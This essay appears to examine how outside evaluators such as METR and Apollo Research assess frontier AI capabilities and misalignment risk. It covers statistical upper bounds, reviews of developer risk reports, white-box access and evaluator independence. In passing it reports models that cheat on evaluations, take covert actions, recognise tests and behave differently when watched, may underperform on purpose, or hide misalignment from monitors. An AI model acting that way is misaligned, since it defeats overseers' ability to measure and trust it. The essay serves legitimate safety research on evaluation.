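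A zero is still evidence. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model in use has the ability, and s the probability that the test would reveal the ability if it were there. After a result of zero, the probability is

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

Suppose the probability that a model has an ability is 30% before testing (π), and the test has a 90% chance of revealing the ability if the model has it (s). If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 4%. If s is only 50%, it falls to 18%. The four premises determine s. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure of the elicitation, 90% sure of the tasks, and 95% sure of each of the other two. If the premises are independent and the test reveals nothing when any of them fails, s is 65%. The model then has a 13% chance of having the ability after a negative result, which is too high to rule out a catastrophic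 ability, even though each premise is likely to be true.

### An upper bound with its assumptions written down

METR has tried to make these premises explicit. It asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about GPT-5, and three months later it did the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time it published a summary of OpenAI's answers beside the assumptions they supported. This is the clearest published attempt at an upper bound.

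METR wanted to rule out that, within the following six months, AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or become able to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. It measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the time horizon to April 2026 using OpenAI's past rate of growth, allowing for the possibility that the company had used similarly capable models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

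Finally, METR argued that a 20-hour horizon isn't enough for either danger. It had found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, so it treated the benchmark as a rough overestimate. In research, there is also a limit of 1/r on the speed-up if people still spend a share r of the original working time reviewing and correcting the AI's output. METR thought that reviewing AI-written code in detail would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. At 15%, the limit would be 6.7. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need AI that works almost without supervision, and agents that often fail day-long tasks aren't reliable enough for that.

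| Premise | METR's own evidence | OpenAI's assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse, and gains were modest beyond 5 million of the 32 million tokens allowed | It had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| Suitable tasks | Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon only to 3 hours 28 minutes | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results |
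| No deliberate underperformance | The model's reasoning showed no sign of it, and the results fitted other benchmarks | It had not suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| Validity for later models | The projection stayed below 20 hours | It had shared confidential information about the projection's assumptions |

METR assumed the assurances were true without verifying them. Its own test of other scaffolds is weak, because it suspected that one of them, Codex, suited a different kind of work, and it had put far less effort into the other than into its usual scaffold. The test therefore can't rule out that a better-suited scaffold would help. METR also called its evidence about underperformance weak. Its check on the tasks is stronger. A hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task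 had a horizon of about 10 hours, so the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was well within the range the suite could cover.

The forecast's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes held for GPT-5.4, which had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. But the forecast covered only OpenAI. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so as a limit on AI in general, the bound would have been wrong within about six months.

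### Conclusions without an upper bound

By June 2026, METR could no longer use failures on its 38 hard tasks to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because Claude Mythos 5 did too well on the tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

The words "fully" and "reliably" limit this conclusion. A few failures can't show that an agent is unable to do something, but they are good evidence that it doesn't do it reliably, at least in that set-up. METR had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, on an open-ended research problem, choose poor measures of success and prioritise the wrong information. These weaknesses would hamper an agent left alone with a project for weeks. The conclusion doesn't rule out an agent that does most of the work while a researcher corrects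 its choices, which could speed up research a great deal.

The rest of METR's support came from the trend in earlier models and from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR concluded from these that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework.

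The trend supports a reasonable best guess about a new model, but it can't replace testing. Evaluators test a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, and if they assume it hasn't, they will reach the same conclusion even when it has. Only the benchmark scores could have come out differently, and they came from the company with the most to gain from a reassuring result, so the conclusion was only partly independent of that company.

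### How much weight rankings and trends can bear

Defenders of outside testing can accept all this and reply that evaluators shouldn't be asked for an upper bound. Evaluators can still find out which of two models is more capable and how fast models are improving, and these comparisons are steadier than any single score because many errors affect both models alike. For example, leaving out the seven faulty tasks raised the horizons of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 by about 28% each, so the newer model's horizon was still about 1.2 times as long. METR also points out that much of the uncertainty in a horizon comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both models.

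This defence holds for errors that models share, but not when a scaffold suits one model better than another. That difference in fit was enough to reverse the order of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A ranking should therefore be based on more than one scaffold, and models with similar scores should count as tied. The growth rate of METR's horizons is more robust, but it also depends on the choice of tasks.

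Trends are most useful for planning. A regulator who knows that horizons double every few months can prepare for next year's models without knowing exactly what this year's can do. Trends are less useful for judging whether a particular release is dangerous. METR said of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. AI is also speeding up research at the companies, which is another reason growth might not continue at the old rate.

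### Reviewing the developer's whole argument

Another approach is for the developer, which has the staff, the data and the responsibility, to write down its full case that the risk is low. The outside evaluator then looks for the weakest step in that case, instead of having to prove the model harmless. The case can include the company's security and monitoring, which no test of the model covers, and it commits the company to specific claims. An evaluator with two weeks may also find a flaw in an argument they could never have built alone.

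METR has reviewed Anthropic's work from outside several times. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR had both the public and the unredacted drafts. It warned at the time that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

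Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of the evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of research ability in earlier models. This made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, so the company surveyed 16 of its own researchers. METR assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that the survey results provided little evidence. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

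The more important criticism was that the argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. By the autumn, METR estimated that AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, which supports this criticism.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same model, also relied partly on public use. METR said it was more confident because customers had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability.

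Public use is in effect a very large elicitation effort. Many thousands of people try their own prompts and scaffolds, and those who get remarkable results tend to publicise them. Public use therefore provides some of the best evidence available for an upper bound on a model's capabilities. But this evidence arrives only after the decision to release the model, it doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, and criminals who find a dangerous use have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

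### Why METR could agree with a conclusion it thought unproven

By August 2026, Anthropic's case had grown much more elaborate. The misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

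Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

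These judgements are consistent. In simplified form,

risk = P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

If the first probability is 1%, the risk can't exceed 1%, however little anyone knows about the other two. If more capable models raise the first probability to 60%, the product of the other two must be below about 1.7% to keep the risk under 1%. The October review found no adequate basis for that much confidence about misalignment. Its reassurance therefore applies only while the models' capabilities remain limited, and in June METR could no longer establish such limits with its own tests.

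Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment also deserves scrutiny. It relies on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic rates each one as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

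Combining several lines of evidence works if they are independent. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the probability of misalignment starts at 20% and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines reduce the probability to 0.3%. If all four depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, they may count as little more than one, which leaves it at 7.7%. There is some reason to suspect an overlap. If Anthropic's tests missed hidden problems in earlier models, experience with those models would look good for the same reason that the new assessment does. METR had already raised a related concern that Opus 4.6's recognition of tests might weaken the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

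Anthropic acknowledges part of this. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often and have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities or propensities may change suddenly with scale. The document also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which may catch errors of reasoning but can't independently support a claim that Claude isn't hiding anything.

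### Whether outsiders have to see inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies may soon be unable to support rigorous claims about loss of control, because models recognise tests and more capable models will probably be better at hiding it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to assume that models always recognise tests and that this affects every black-box result.

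The best evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages in which OpenAI's o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes were in the expected direction, which makes them hard to attribute to an accident of editing. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it recognises a test. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity detected unspoken recognition of a test at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it at a rate of only 0.8%.

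These results are strong evidence that a low rate of misbehaviour in an ordinary test may be misleading, but such tests can still detect misbehaviour. Even with its reasoning untouched, o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, so a black-box test would have found the problem but underestimated its rate by nearly half. Observed misbehaviour proves that a model sometimes misbehaves, but good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence that it never does. Tests of capability have the same asymmetry.

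Apollo therefore proposes that outside evaluators get a model's raw reasoning and activations, the right to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, outsiders should be able to do so too. More generally, they should have whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary. Apollo would benefit from this as an evaluator, but the case for equal access doesn't depend on its interests. If a company needed to suppress recognition of a test to trust its own results, it is hard to see why an outsider wouldn't need to do the same.

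METR's reviews suggest that access helps, but less decisively than Apollo's argument implies. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not have learned this by prompting the models. In November, after a much deeper investigation, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both times, inside information changed METR's view of something important, but it did not produce certainty, even in November.

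How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to claim. An outside evaluator can show that a model can break into a network, or that it sometimes cheats. To claim that a highly capable model wouldn't misuse its abilities, an evaluator needs to see how the company trained it, what the company's monitoring catches and, as far as the tools allow, what happens inside the model. Even with that access, the tools may not be good enough to support the claim.

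### What closeness costs

Access depends on the developer's goodwill, so an evaluator may not be able to remain independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

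Gyges argues that METR is too close to AI companies, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

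Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access but a bank can't remove its supervisor. The objection about staffing also has merit. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report, the embedded team has six members. Anthropic gave them office space and computers, and can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't supervise a company that continuously trains and uses frontier models.

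METR's published reviews count against the stronger suspicion that closeness has made it lenient. It called one of Anthropic's cases inadequate and another far from adequate, and thought it plausible that the company had crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please would have avoided saying any of this. Still, METR agreed that the risk was low in all four of the 2026 reviews discussed here. It may have agreed because the risk really was low, or because it felt free to criticise the reasoning but was reluctant to dispute the result. Readers who see only the verdicts can't tell which explanation is right.

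Cotra proposes that outsiders spend less effort checking safety cases and more producing evidence, as scientists do, and that they publish as much of it as possible. Outside researchers could then see whether an investigation was competent and tough, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator. Rival companies would also learn enough about which safety practices work to copy them, and people with no financial stake in AI could help set standards.

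If METR published its evidence, readers could check its judgement for themselves, so its social ties would matter less, though publishing wouldn't give it any authority. Cotra works at METR, so the proposal would also expose her own organisation to criticism. In practice, the published evidence may be incomplete. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include the prompts its AI assistants used. A company that controls the evidence can also prevent readers from checking the conclusion, as Anthropic did with its redactions to METR's November assessment.
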